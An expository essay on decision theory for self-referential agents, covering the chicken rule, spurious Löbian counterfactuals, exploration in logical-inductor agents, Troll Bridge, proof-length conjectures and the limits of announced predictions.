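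Suppose that A takes the ten exactly when the symbol gives that action a probability of 0. If the action's actual probability were 0.2, the distribution would assign probability 1 to the symbol's value being between 0.1 and 0.3, and therefore to A not taking the ten. The actual probability would then be 0, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens with any other positive number, so the actual probability is 0. The distribution therefore assigns probability 1 to the symbol's value being above 0, since A would otherwise take the ten. It also assigns probability 1 to the value being below a tenth, below a thousandth, and below any other positive fraction, so it treats the value as infinitesimal. The rule isn't triggered, even though the actual probability of taking the ten is 0. An agent that uses the symbol can divide one infinitesimal by another, but the rule doesn't ensure that the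 result is sensible.

A reader of *Decision Theory* proposed that A always keep an infinitesimal chance ε of taking either bill, and look for a proof of how its utility depends on p, its probability of taking the ten. With the two bills, utility is 5 + 5p, so A makes p as large as it can. If A instead found a spurious proof that the ten pays nothing, it would take the five with probability 1 − ε. Its utility would then be slightly more than 5, but the proof implies slightly less, so acting on the proof can't make its conclusion true.

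Garrabrant's reply added a twin with the same source code. Each takes a bill, and if they take different bills, both get nothing. A can prove that the twin does whatever A does, so the utility is 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, A may also be able to prove that the twin takes the five. Then A gets 5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten, so the utility is 5 − 5p. If A takes the five whenever it finds two conflicting formulas, so does the twin, which completes the Löbian argument that the twin takes the five. The reader answered that the twins have separate random chances, so A can prove only that they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². Garrabrant suggested, as one repair, that A respond to a conflict by taking an action for which the two formulas give different values. This is very close to the chicken rule, and Garrabrant thought that an agent with such a rule wouldn't really need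 the rest of the proposal.

### Small doubts are not enough

People often object that no agent can be completely sure what it will do, because it can't know its own hardware perfectly. A small doubt does get rid of 0/0, but it doesn't make the answer right. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It could go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left for that reason, its reasoning has gone wrong.

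An agent that uses probabilities can also choose a five over a ten. Suppose A assigns a probability of 0.001 to taking the ten, all of it from hardware faults, and thinks that a faulty A would drop the bill four times out of five. The probability of taking the ten and ending up with 10 is 0.0002, so the expected utility of taking the ten is 10 × 0.0002 / 0.001, which is 2. A takes the five because 5 is more than 2. Doubt about the situation doesn't always help either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still find a spurious proof about what happens in that case.

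### Taking the other action now and then

Agents that learn from experience can take a more direct approach and try each action occasionally to see what happens. This is usually called epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the probability of trying an action other than the one that looks best.

Much of the work on this question uses logical inductors, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced. A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what a long computation will output, and improves these probabilities over time. An agent built on one can therefore be unsure of its own action even though it has its own source code. *Musings on Exploration* describes an exploration step in which such an agent takes an action if it is sufficiently certain that it won't.

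Unlike the chicken rule, which it closely resembles, this rule does fire. Suppose the threshold is 0.01. If the inductor kept giving the ten a probability below 0.01, A would take the ten every time, and the inductor would learn that its estimate was too low. If A otherwise prefers the five, the probability settles near 0.01, and A takes the ten about once in a hundred decisions, at moments it can't foresee. Demski and Garrabrant say the agent must not be able to foresee them. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They think a good way to keep exploration unpredictable is for the agent to switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of the one it will take.

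Suppose A faces the two bills 10,000 times, starting with the spurious belief that the ten is worth nothing. Without exploration, it takes the five every time and earns $50,000. If it instead has a 0.01 chance each round of taking the bill it thinks is worse, it first tries the ten after about 100 rounds on average. If that one trial is enough to change its mind, it takes the ten in 99% of the later rounds, earning 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = $9.95 per round and about $99,000 in total. Continued exploration costs it five cents a round, far less than the $4.95 a round it gains over always taking the five.

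Exploration does much more harm when some actions are irreversible. If an agent's alternative at every decision is to shut itself off permanently, there is a 95% chance that it will have done so by its 300th decision. Garrabrant suggested that an agent could explore extremely rarely and learn mostly by simulating worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But this assumes that the rest of the world doesn't also react to what happens in those simulated worlds.

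An agent can also explore less over time, as long as exploration doesn't decline too quickly. A logical inductor's probabilities behave like prices in a market of traders who bet on sentences. A trader can bet heavily that a good action would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the action, the bet is never settled and the trader never loses. *Density zero exploration* therefore requires the exploration probabilities to add up to infinity over all the agent's decisions, so that a trader who keeps making such bets has no limit on its losses. A probability of 1/2ⁿ at the nth decision adds up to only 1, and a rich enough trader can survive that. A probability of 1/n adds up to infinity, but still leads to only about ten explorations in the first 10,000 decisions.

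### When the world can tell the difference

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Suppose that A plays Newcomb's problem many times, and that the predictor knows A's usual choice but can't foresee when A will explore. The predictor fills the closed box if A usually takes one box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

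| A's usual choice | Usual payoff | Choice when exploring | Payoff when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 1,000,000 | both boxes | 1,001,000 |
| both boxes | 1,000 | one box | 0 |

If A usually takes one box, it learns from exploration that taking both brings 1,000 more. It switches, and the predictor starts leaving the closed box empty. A then learns from exploration that taking one box brings nothing, so it never switches back. What A has learned about past outcomes is all correct, but it ends up with 1,000 a round when it could have had a million.

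*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent that is trying to imitate A. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation brings 2. When A defects at random, the imitator can't predict it and still cooperates, so A gets 3 and learns to defect. The imitator then learns to defect too, and both get 1. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that happens only as a random experiment, so exploration makes stealing look attractive, even though an applicant who regularly steals wouldn't get the job.

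*Predictable Exploration* proposes exploring in a way that others can foresee. In Newcomb's problem, A would sometimes take one box when the predictor expected it to, find the million, and learn that taking one box earns more. The post raises two difficulties. If A can also foresee its own exploration, the other actions may again have probabilities too low to learn from. And in a Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that sees A about to cooperate can defect.

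The post proposes to handle the second difficulty by having A explore whole policies, such as cooperating with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other player's. An opponent that predicts this has some reason to cooperate, though the post concedes that a shrewd one might hold out for better terms. A could handle the first difficulty by choosing its policy with an inductor that has run for only a short time. That inductor would be uncertain of the choice, but other agents that have run theirs for longer could predict it. However, an inductor stopped too early makes foolish choices, and the author couldn't say how long it needs to run.

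### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work on learning agents approaches the same division by zero differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and plans accordingly. It is not part of these environments and never has to predict itself. The paper's agents instead have beliefs about whole "universes" that include both the agent and its surroundings, so they predict their own next action as well as what they will observe.

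To choose, such an agent sets aside its prediction of its own action and asks what it expects to observe given each action it could take. That expectation is undefined for any action it gives probability 0. The paper therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give every possible history, including every possible action, a probability above zero. The agent can meet this requirement by including, among the universes it considers, one in which everything happens at random. It can then compare its options even when it is 99.99% sure of its next action, without ever having to do anything odd.

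Even when the agent can compare the expected utilities of its actions, the comparison can be wrong. Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills considers only two universes. In one, with a weight of 0.999, it always takes the five and gets 5. In the other, with a weight of 0.001, it picks a bill by tossing a coin and gets 0, 5 or 10 at random, regardless of which it picks. The agent gives taking the ten a probability of 0.0005, so it can calculate the expected utility of doing so. But that estimate comes entirely from the random universe, where the average payoff is 5. The agent sees no advantage in the ten, and if it keeps taking the five, it never finds out otherwise. A little uncertainty about its own choice is therefore not enough to prevent this mistake, though the paper's agents consider far more universes and might not make it.

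The paper's main guarantee is that an agent's predictions converge on the truth if it gives some weight to the universe it is really in. This doesn't close the gap, because the guarantee covers only what the agent observes, and it observes nothing about an action that it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in games, their agents approach a state in which each does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about the alternatives.

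An agent can predict itself without running into the division by zero. Meulemans and colleagues describe an earlier design, Self-AIXI, by Catt and others (2023), which has one set of beliefs about its own policy and a separate set about its environment. It can be certain that it won't take the ten and still work out what taking the ten would bring, because its environment model takes the action as an input, however unlikely that action is. But because its beliefs are separate, Self-AIXI learns nothing about other agents from its own choices. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, an agent with joint beliefs can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose joint beliefs largely for this reason, and joint beliefs are why their agent needs the grain of uncertainty.

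## Does the rule make the agent judge its options correctly?

When S is sound, the chicken rule guarantees that S never proves A()≠a, so S proves at most one utility for each action. In Newcomb's problem, that utility was correct because S could derive it from U's code. But the rule doesn't guarantee a correct utility in every world. Benja Fallenstein found a world in which S proves exactly one utility for each of two actions, but the one it proves for the better action is wrong.

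### Worlds in which the agent does something else

A model of S is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, that obeys all of S's axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of PA. PA also has other models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus "numbers" larger than every one of them. S proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all of S's models. So if S doesn't prove A()≠5, then A()=5 in at least one model.

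S proves A()=5 → U()=5 exactly when U returns 5 in every model of S in which A returns 5. Fallenstein calls these models the agent's "impossible possible worlds". The chicken rule guarantees that there is at least one model in which A takes the five. Without the rule there may be none, and then every conditional about taking the five holds because there is no counterexample.

A program with fixed code can return 5 in one model and 10 in another because of the extra numbers. □P means that some number encodes a proof of P. In a model with extra numbers, one of them can satisfy the definition of "encodes a proof of P" even though it doesn't correspond to any proof that someone could write down. So there are models in which "S proves A()≠5" is true even though S doesn't prove it. In such a model, the oracle answers yes in the chicken step, and A returns 5.

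If S really proves a utility for each action, A takes the action it actually rejects only in models where the chicken step is triggered. Every real proof is also a proof in every model, so A always has its real conditionals. A model might add a second, conflicting utility for some action, but two utilities for one action amount to a proof that A doesn't take it, which triggers the chicken step. Otherwise, A compares the same numbers as in reality and takes the same bill. So when A considers what would happen if it took the other bill, it considers only worlds where it takes that bill *because* S has "proved" that it won't.

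This does no harm with two ordinary bills, because U pays 5 whenever A takes the five, whatever the reason. It matters if the payoff depends on what S proves.

### A ten-dollar bill with a condition attached

In Fallenstein's world, the five always pays 5. The ten pays 10, unless S proves that A doesn't take it, in which case it pays nothing:

- U()=10 if A()=10 and S doesn't prove A()≠10
- U()=5 if A()=5
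- U()=0 if A()=10 and S proves A()≠10

The third case requires S to prove a falsehood, so it never happens when S is sound. Any program that takes the ten therefore gets 10, including one that returns 10 without any reasoning. But the agent with the chicken rule takes the five. S can carry out the following derivation about Slepnev's three-step agent.

1. Suppose □(A()=10 → U()=0), and suppose that A takes the ten.
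2. If A got past the chicken step, it had 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and no other numbers, since a second utility for either bill would have set off the chicken step. It would then have taken the five.
3. So A took the ten in the chicken step, which means □(A()≠10).
4. By the third case above, U()=0.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that □(A()=10 → U()=0) implies A()=10 → U()=0. By Löb's theorem, S proves A()=10 → U()=0.

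A compares 5 with 0 and takes the five. The conditional about the ten is a spurious counterfactual, but S reached it without ever proving A()≠10. (Fallenstein's own proof is for the agent in provability logic, which has no separate chicken step. It uses the order of that agent's search but otherwise runs the same way.)

In Newcomb's problem, S also proved the correct utility, so it couldn't prove a wrong one. Here S can't prove the correct utility, because if it proved A()=10 → U()=10 as well as a wrong utility for the same action, it would prove A()≠10, which the rule excludes. Benson-Tilsen's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only worlds where S can prove the correct utility for each action.

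Any agent A is bound to be punished in an "evil" world that rewards programs for acting differently from A and punishes them for acting the same. Fallenstein thinks this is no reason to dismiss the conditional ten, because the two cases differ. In the evil world another program would do better, but A would be punished whichever action it took, so it overlooked no better action. With the conditional ten, it seems that A itself could have taken the bill and got 10. Fallenstein also considers giving the agent a stronger formal system than the one whose proofs the world checks. This blocks the derivation, but somebody can write a world that checks for proofs in the stronger system, and the problem returns.

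The example is awkward because nothing warns of it. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, written just before, Fallenstein had proposed a test that someone judging an agent from outside could use to determine what an action *would have* led to. Action a leads to utility u if S proves A()=a → U()=u and S doesn't prove A()≠a. The second condition excludes conditionals that S can prove only by refuting the premise. The test returns no answer if S rules the action out or doesn't settle its utility. Suppose a world rewards action 1 if S is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. S can't prove what utility either action leads to, so the test returns no answer and nobody should expect the agent to choose well.

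Fallenstein calls a case "fully informative" if the test gives an answer for every action. In such cases, the agent provably takes the action that the test ranks highest. The world with the conditional ten is fully informative. The test gives 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so A's choice of the five was the best one by the test's standard.

### Troll Bridge

Fallenstein's world refers to proofs about the agent's own action, which makes it look contrived. A related example by Sam Eisenstat refers only to whether S is consistent. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story in which an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. If the agent crosses, it gets 10 if S is consistent and −10 if S is inconsistent. If it doesn't cross, it gets 0.

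The agent, A, is the one from provability logic that tries utilities from best to worst and stays if it finds no proof. S can prove the following.

1. Suppose □(A crosses → U()=−10), and suppose that A crosses.
2. A's code lets it cross only if S proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0. The search never gets as far down as −10, because S proves that staying yields 0.
3. So S has proved two different utilities for crossing, and therefore proves that A doesn't cross.
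4. From this S also proves that crossing yields 10, since a false premise implies anything. A crosses whenever such a proof exists, and S can verify that it does, so S proves that A crosses. S has now proved a contradiction.
5. S is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U()=−10.
6. This shows that □(A crosses → U()=−10) implies A crosses → U()=−10. By Löb's theorem, S proves that if A crosses, U()=−10.

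A therefore stays. (Demski's post first supposes that A crosses and then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition, and a reader objected that this isn't valid in general. Making both suppositions first, as above, avoids the difficulty.)

Demski doesn't blame this agent for staying. It acts only on proofs, and by Gödel's second theorem S can't prove that S is consistent, so the agent could never prove the bridge safe. But the conditional bothers him, because A is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, when one would expect it to have no idea what would happen. A also seems to reason as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

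A reader pointed out that the argument depends on A's last line, "if you find nothing, stay". If A crossed by default, line 2 would fail. Demski replied that an agent whose good sense depends on its default action is already worrying. He also suggested changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge if A crosses by default. He thought the proof would still work, though he hadn't checked it in detail. In the changed version, A no longer appears to control arithmetic, but it still avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of its own madness.

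### An agent that could take the risk

An agent that weighs probabilities should do better, since it can cross without being certain. In Demski's second version, the agent gives probability 1 to everything S proves and 0 to everything S refutes. If crossing has probability 0, the agent crosses. If staying has probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

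The same circular argument appears here. Suppose S proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses. The agent's expected utility is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it must have crossed under the probability-zero rule, and the bridge blows up. This argument can be carried out in S, so by Löb's theorem S proves that crossing yields −10. The agent gives this probability 1 and stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose an explosion loses the agent only 0.000001, and the agent is 99% sure that its logic is consistent. If it treated the bridge as an ordinary gamble, it would expect about 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 from crossing. Instead, it expects −0.000001 and stays. It still assigns some probability to crossing, because it would cross if that probability were 0. But it assigns all of that probability to cases in which the chicken rule makes it cross. Fallenstein's agent had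 the same problem with its models.

Several readers thought that a more realistic agent, unsure about logic itself, would cross. Demski answered that such an agent still has to believe a proof once it finds one, and that this proof is short. Another reader objected that the argument then uses □ in two senses. If □ means "S proves", a limited agent may not have seen the proof and may cross for good reasons. If □ means "the agent has found a proof", then □ describes a finite search, and the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. Demski agreed that he needs the second meaning. He pointed to a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, due to Andrew Critch, and said that it requires extra assumptions because a limited search may miss the relevant proof. So the result is less secure for limited agents than for ideal ones.

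Random exploration doesn't clearly help. An agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it's a good idea, so the corresponding troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. Demski claims, without including a proof, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the Löbian proof and stop.

A troll like this can also trouble an agent that learns only from rewards and never proves anything. If the agent starts out expecting the worst, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up each time, and never learns that crossing can be safe. If it starts out expecting a good result, it crosses routinely and does well. Demski doesn't count this as the same problem. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he says that a real Troll Bridge must stop the agent whatever its initial beliefs, while leaving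 the sense that it could have just crossed. A troll that punished every possible reason for crossing would meet only the first condition, because the agent would be right to stay away.

### Is the agent confused?

Some readers who discussed the post thought the agent's reasoning was sensible. One explained it roughly this way. I only cross if I have proved that crossing is a good idea, so if I cross, I must have proved that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge blows up, and I had better not cross. Another reader denied that the agent claims any control over its sanity. If a man jumps off a roof only when he can "prove" that jumping is wise, the reader argued, his jump shows that his logic is broken, but jumping didn't break it.

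The agent's conditional is hard to fault as a prediction. Somebody who knew A's code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that S is inconsistent and expect the explosion. A third reader agreed that the conditional was right for an onlooker but said it was wrong for the agent itself. An agent deciding what to do should consider what its action would cause and ignore what the action would reveal about whether its logic is consistent.

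Demski compares the case to the smoking lesion, a standard problem for evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be. A lesion makes people likely to smoke and also likely to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing to smoke in order to avoid the bad news seems foolish, since smoking doesn't affect whether the lesion is there. Likewise, what A does about the bridge doesn't affect whether S is consistent. According to Demski, an agent that chooses by proofs adds its action to the facts it knows and looks at what follows. Evidential decision theory works the same way, so it isn't surprising that both make the same mistake.

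His other comparison is with chess. A player sees that she can put her queen in danger and force mate in four moves. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger, that a bad player would bungle the mate, and that she would therefore lose if she made the move. So she doesn't make it. A reader replied that if her skill varies from day to day and her last few moves were poor, she has good reason to avoid plans that need precise play later. Demski conceded this and narrowed his complaint. He accepted that she can reasonably expect to play badly after a move that looks bad on independent grounds. He objected only to circular reasoning, in which she classes the move as bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and expects to play badly only because she has classed the move as bad.

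He then also conceded that the agent that needs proofs might belong with the sensible players. It has an independent reason to distrust crossing, because it can never prove the bridge safe and so would cross only if something had gone wrong. The agent with probabilities lacks that reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk, and its only grounds for thinking that crossing is a mistake is the circular proof. The defence about the onlooker doesn't help this agent either, because the onlooker would expect an explosion only on learning that the agent never takes the gamble, and whether to take it is what the agent is supposed to be deciding.

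Some supporters of proof-based agents accept that the agent controls the consistency of S and conclude that the problem is unfair. One reader argued on the agent's behalf that if a ball both stopped and kept rolling, arithmetic would be inconsistent, so in that sense the consistency of arithmetic depends on the ball, and it may as well depend on the agent too. The reader added that an agent that can't prove its logic consistent shouldn't treat this as impossible. Demski replied that the agent can prove that the ball won't do both, and is unsure only about the consistency of PA. He didn't find such control absurd in itself, but he objected that it is strange to be certain of an explosion merely because one is certain of it, and that agents who think this way end up with less. He also said that his verdict on the proof-based agent depends entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent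 to believe that it has this control.

Another reader suggested that the agent could notice where its reasoning was heading and stop, or go back to what it believed before. But because the harmful proof is short, the agent would have to stop very early to be safe, when its other beliefs are still poor. Demski also noted that in some problems going back hurts the agent in two ways, because others still respond to what it had worked out and it no longer has the knowledge it needs to respond to them.

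Demski calls the result a catch-22, because circular proofs can lead the agent to refuse the ten if it doesn't use the chicken rule and to refuse to cross the bridge if it does. He doesn't recommend dropping the rule, because the proofs against taking the ten are much more common. He also mentions the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard for any agent of this kind to solve.

### Facts that go along with the action

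In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, Chris Leong argues that the rule fails even at the job it was designed for. Imagine an agent that always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and never pictures a number otherwise. From a scan of its brain, we prove that it will picture a 5. We haven't proved anything about which bill it takes. But if it took the ten, it would picture a 10 as well as the 5, although it pictures only one number. From this contradiction we can prove that taking the ten would pay any amount we like. Leong's second case replaces the picture with a perfect predictor. We prove that the predictor will predict "five", and taking the ten would mean that it had also predicted "ten". In both cases, Leong says, the rule never applies, because nobody has proved anything about the action itself.

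For the agent with an oracle, this is a mistake. Suppose S proves that A pictures a 5 and no other number, and also that A pictures a 10 if it takes the ten. Then S also proves A()≠10. The oracle detects anything S proves, by any route, so it says yes when A asks about A()≠10, and A takes the ten. That would make A()≠10 false, and a sound S proves nothing false, so S can't prove both facts about the picture. If it can prove the link between the picture and the action, it can't prove which picture A will have. The same goes for the predictor. The chicken rule makes A's action unprovable in S, along with every fact from which S could derive it.

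Leong writes about what "we" could prove, and someone with a brain scan or a stronger theory than S may well be able to prove that A takes the five. That person's proofs about what the ten would have paid are then worthless, but A doesn't use them to choose. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited or haphazard prover, which might find the fact about the picture and derive an absurd utility from it without ever proving the sentence A()≠10. Nesov's guard, which checks proofs in order of length, would catch this.

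Leong also complains more generally that the rule is a "hack", because it removes one contradiction without defining how an agent should work out what would happen if it acted differently. Fallenstein's world and Troll Bridge support this complaint better than Leong's own cases do. Supposing that the agent takes the 5 causes trouble because it contradicts the agent's choice of the 10, and the chicken step tests for such contradictions. In Troll Bridge, crossing goes along with S being inconsistent, which S can't refute because it can't prove its own consistency. So crossing never leads to a contradiction in S, the chicken step isn't triggered, and the agent is left with a false picture of what crossing would do.

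### Do shorter proofs mark the genuine conditionals?

Before Demski told the story of the troll, Eisenstat had used the underlying example against a different proposal. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length separates genuine conditionals from spurious ones. If S has a proof of "if φ, then ψ" that is much shorter than any proof of "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ really is what would happen if φ were true. This works for the two bills. "If A takes the ten, it gets 10" follows from a few lines of U's code, while "if A takes the ten, it doesn't get 10" can only come from a proof that A leaves the ten, which may require following A's whole search. The conjecture, nicknamed the Trolljecture, was deliberately informal because nobody had a definition of what "really would happen" to test it against.

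*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's reply. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if S is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 gives 5. The problem is Troll Bridge with different numbers. The agent is as simple as possible. It takes action 1 if S proves A()=1 → U()=10, and otherwise it takes action 2.

S proves that action 1 yields 0. Suppose A()=1. Then A found a proof in S that A()=1 → U()=10. S can also verify that this proof exists and that A acts on it, so S proves A()=1. S therefore proves U()=10. Since action 1 yields 10 only if S is consistent, S has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S is then inconsistent, so U()=0.

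S has no proof at all that action 1 gives anything else. In some models S is "inconsistent", and in those A finds its proof, takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture therefore implies that A would have got 0 by taking action 1. But S is consistent, and most people would say that action 1 would have given 10. Even someone who is unsure about this case should be surprised by a method that gives 0 with certainty.

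The example also works when both proofs exist, as a version in Eisenstat's post shows. If A searches only for proofs up to some length n, S can prove A()=1 → U()=10 by writing out A's run and showing that A doesn't take action 1. That proof must be longer than n, since otherwise A would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 gives utility 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, which is roughly the number of digits in n. For a large enough n, the wrong conditional therefore has by far the shorter proof.

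The post traces the error to the step from "A takes action 1" to "A must have found a proof". The step is logically valid, but finding the proof is what causes A to take action 1, so the argument runs from the effect back to its cause. When people ask what would happen if they did something else, they usually hold fixed whatever came before the action and follow only what comes after. In a network of causes and effects, the standard way to do this is to cut the links leading into the action and keep the links leading out. Eisenstat's post says that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logic. The derivations for the conditional ten and for Troll Bridge take the same backward step, from the action to what must have caused the agent's code to output it.

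*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding the missing fact. The method starts from A()=1 together with the axiom that S is consistent. These premises contradict each other, so they prove every statement, but some proofs are shorter than others. U's code gives a short proof that action 1 yields 10, while the proof that it yields 0 is longer because it has to go through Gödel's theorem. The method scores each answer by comparing the lengths of the shortest proofs for and against it, and here 10 gets the high score. The post suggests that a mathematician can similarly reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because it takes a very long proof to reach the contradiction. It was posted with only moderate confidence, and a later note at the top reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

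*Counterfactual Induction* takes proof length as its starting point anyway and looks for a consistent set of scores for what happens in impossible worlds.

The scores in *Counterfactual Induction* can't always be probabilities. Take four events of which exactly one happens, and suppose every group of one, two or three of them gets a score of about 1/2. There are four groups of three, so their scores add up to about 2. Probabilities for those groups would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups.

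## Can others still predict the agent, and should it want them to?

The chicken rule protects an agent from proofs in its own system, S. But others may also try to predict the agent, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem or the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that sees their predictions can likewise do the opposite. This works in fewer cases than it seems to, and an agent that succeeds may end up worse off.

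### A prediction shown to its subject

Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. If Bob, a test subject, hears that he will do something with a probability of 50% or more, he doesn't do it, and if he hears a lower probability, he does. The machine is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers then ask it what Bob will do if they show him its answer, and Bob will do the opposite of whatever it answers.

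Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions that can't all hold: one process, f, correctly predicts every process; another, g, always does something other than the prediction it receives; and g receives f's prediction of what g will do. The halting problem has the same form. There, the first assumption must be false, because if f were a program, g could contain a copy of it, and so g would exist too.

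One could instead deny that Bob is able to rebel. Askell finds this defensible when Bob is predicting his own action, since he may be unable to avoid knowing what he will do between forming an intention and acting on it. It is much less plausible when someone else makes the prediction. She therefore takes seriously the claim that a free agent's choice won't always be predictable, even given full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent uses no randomness. She concludes that the claim could be true but perhaps shouldn't worry us much, because the failures arise where a prediction affects what is being predicted.

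Even the modest version confuses predicting Bob with telling him the prediction. Suppose the machine shows Bob "90%" and writes "he won't do it" in a log that he never sees. The logged prediction is correct, and a researcher who reads the 90% over Bob's shoulder can predict him just as well, because Bob's rule is simple and fully known. The machine's only limitation is that any number it shows Bob will be wrong.

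A cautious predictor reports only what a sound system proves, so nothing the agent does can falsify it. But Nesov points out that if the agent looks for such a report in order to contradict it, the report becomes impossible, and the predictor may make no prediction. The same happens to S under the chicken rule.

### Announcing a probability

Bob's response jumps at 50%. If someone's response changes gradually with the forecast, a forecaster can tell her a probability that remains correct after she hears it. Suppose a woman who hears that she will go to a party with probability p then goes with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster announces 0.8, she goes with probability 0.32. If he announces 0.2, she goes with probability 0.68. But if he announces 0.5, she goes with probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct even though she reacted to it.

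The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would act on them and change the result. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public price forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument that year about elections, where a published poll may draw voters to the leader or the underdog. Both arguments rest on a theorem about continuous functions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain with a drawing for the case of a single number.

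A square graph can show the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, with the two equal along the diagonal. A continuous response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Bob's line runs along the top of the square until 0.5, then jumps to the bottom without ever touching the diagonal.

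The theorem guarantees that a correct announcement exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe him. If the woman reacts half as strongly, her probability of going is 0.8 − 0.3p. If the forecaster still announces 0.5, her probability of going will be 0.65. The correct announcement is about 0.62.

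In simple cases he can find the right prediction by trial and error. If he starts with 0.8 and then always announces the frequency he last observed, the original response gives 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, and the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 40% each time. If the response were steeper than one for one, the errors would grow. The search can also fail because there is no correct prediction to find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

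A forecaster who randomises doesn't need people's behaviour to change continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that such a forecaster can learn from experience to match outcomes on average, without knowing beforehand how people will respond. For example, the forecaster could show Bob 49% half of the time and 50% the other half. Bob acts when he sees 49% but not when he sees 50%, so he acts half of the time, which is very close to the average forecast. But each single forecast is useless, as sorting the record into 49s and 50s would show.

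Correct forecasts can also be uninformative. Suppose people take an action with whatever probability the forecaster announces. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1 would both be correct, but only a forecast of 1 would make the outcome certain. Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of this kind of correctness while explaining none of the variation in what people do.

### The paradox of predictability

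Philosophers came to the same puzzle from determinism. If the laws of nature and the present state of the world fix everything that will happen, then someone who knew both should be able to predict everything. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, adapts an argument of Michael Scriven's against this. In the argument, someone with that knowledge tells you what you will do, but your policy is to do something else. Most people would say nothing stops you from following that policy.

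Ismael's later paper, *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), replaces the person with a device that is easy to build. For example, a lamp can have two buttons, marked "it will light" and "it will stay dark", with the first wired to keep it dark and the second to light it. Whichever button someone presses, the prediction is wrong, even though nobody would credit the lamp with free will.

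Rummens and Cuypers (2010) conclude that in a deterministic universe, an outside observer could in principle predict everything, but a predictor inside the universe can't, because its predictions are among the causes of what happens. They concede that this is no direct evidence of human freedom, though they conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. They also warn that a secret prediction may not stay secret if the predictor acts on it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, if the predictor used a glass box, anyone who looked could tell what it had predicted.

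*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. This seems right when the prediction is announced to the agent. "He correctly predicted that she would leave, and on hearing this she stayed" is a contradiction whatever the laws of nature, even in a random universe. Even a prophet who simply saw the future could not make it true.

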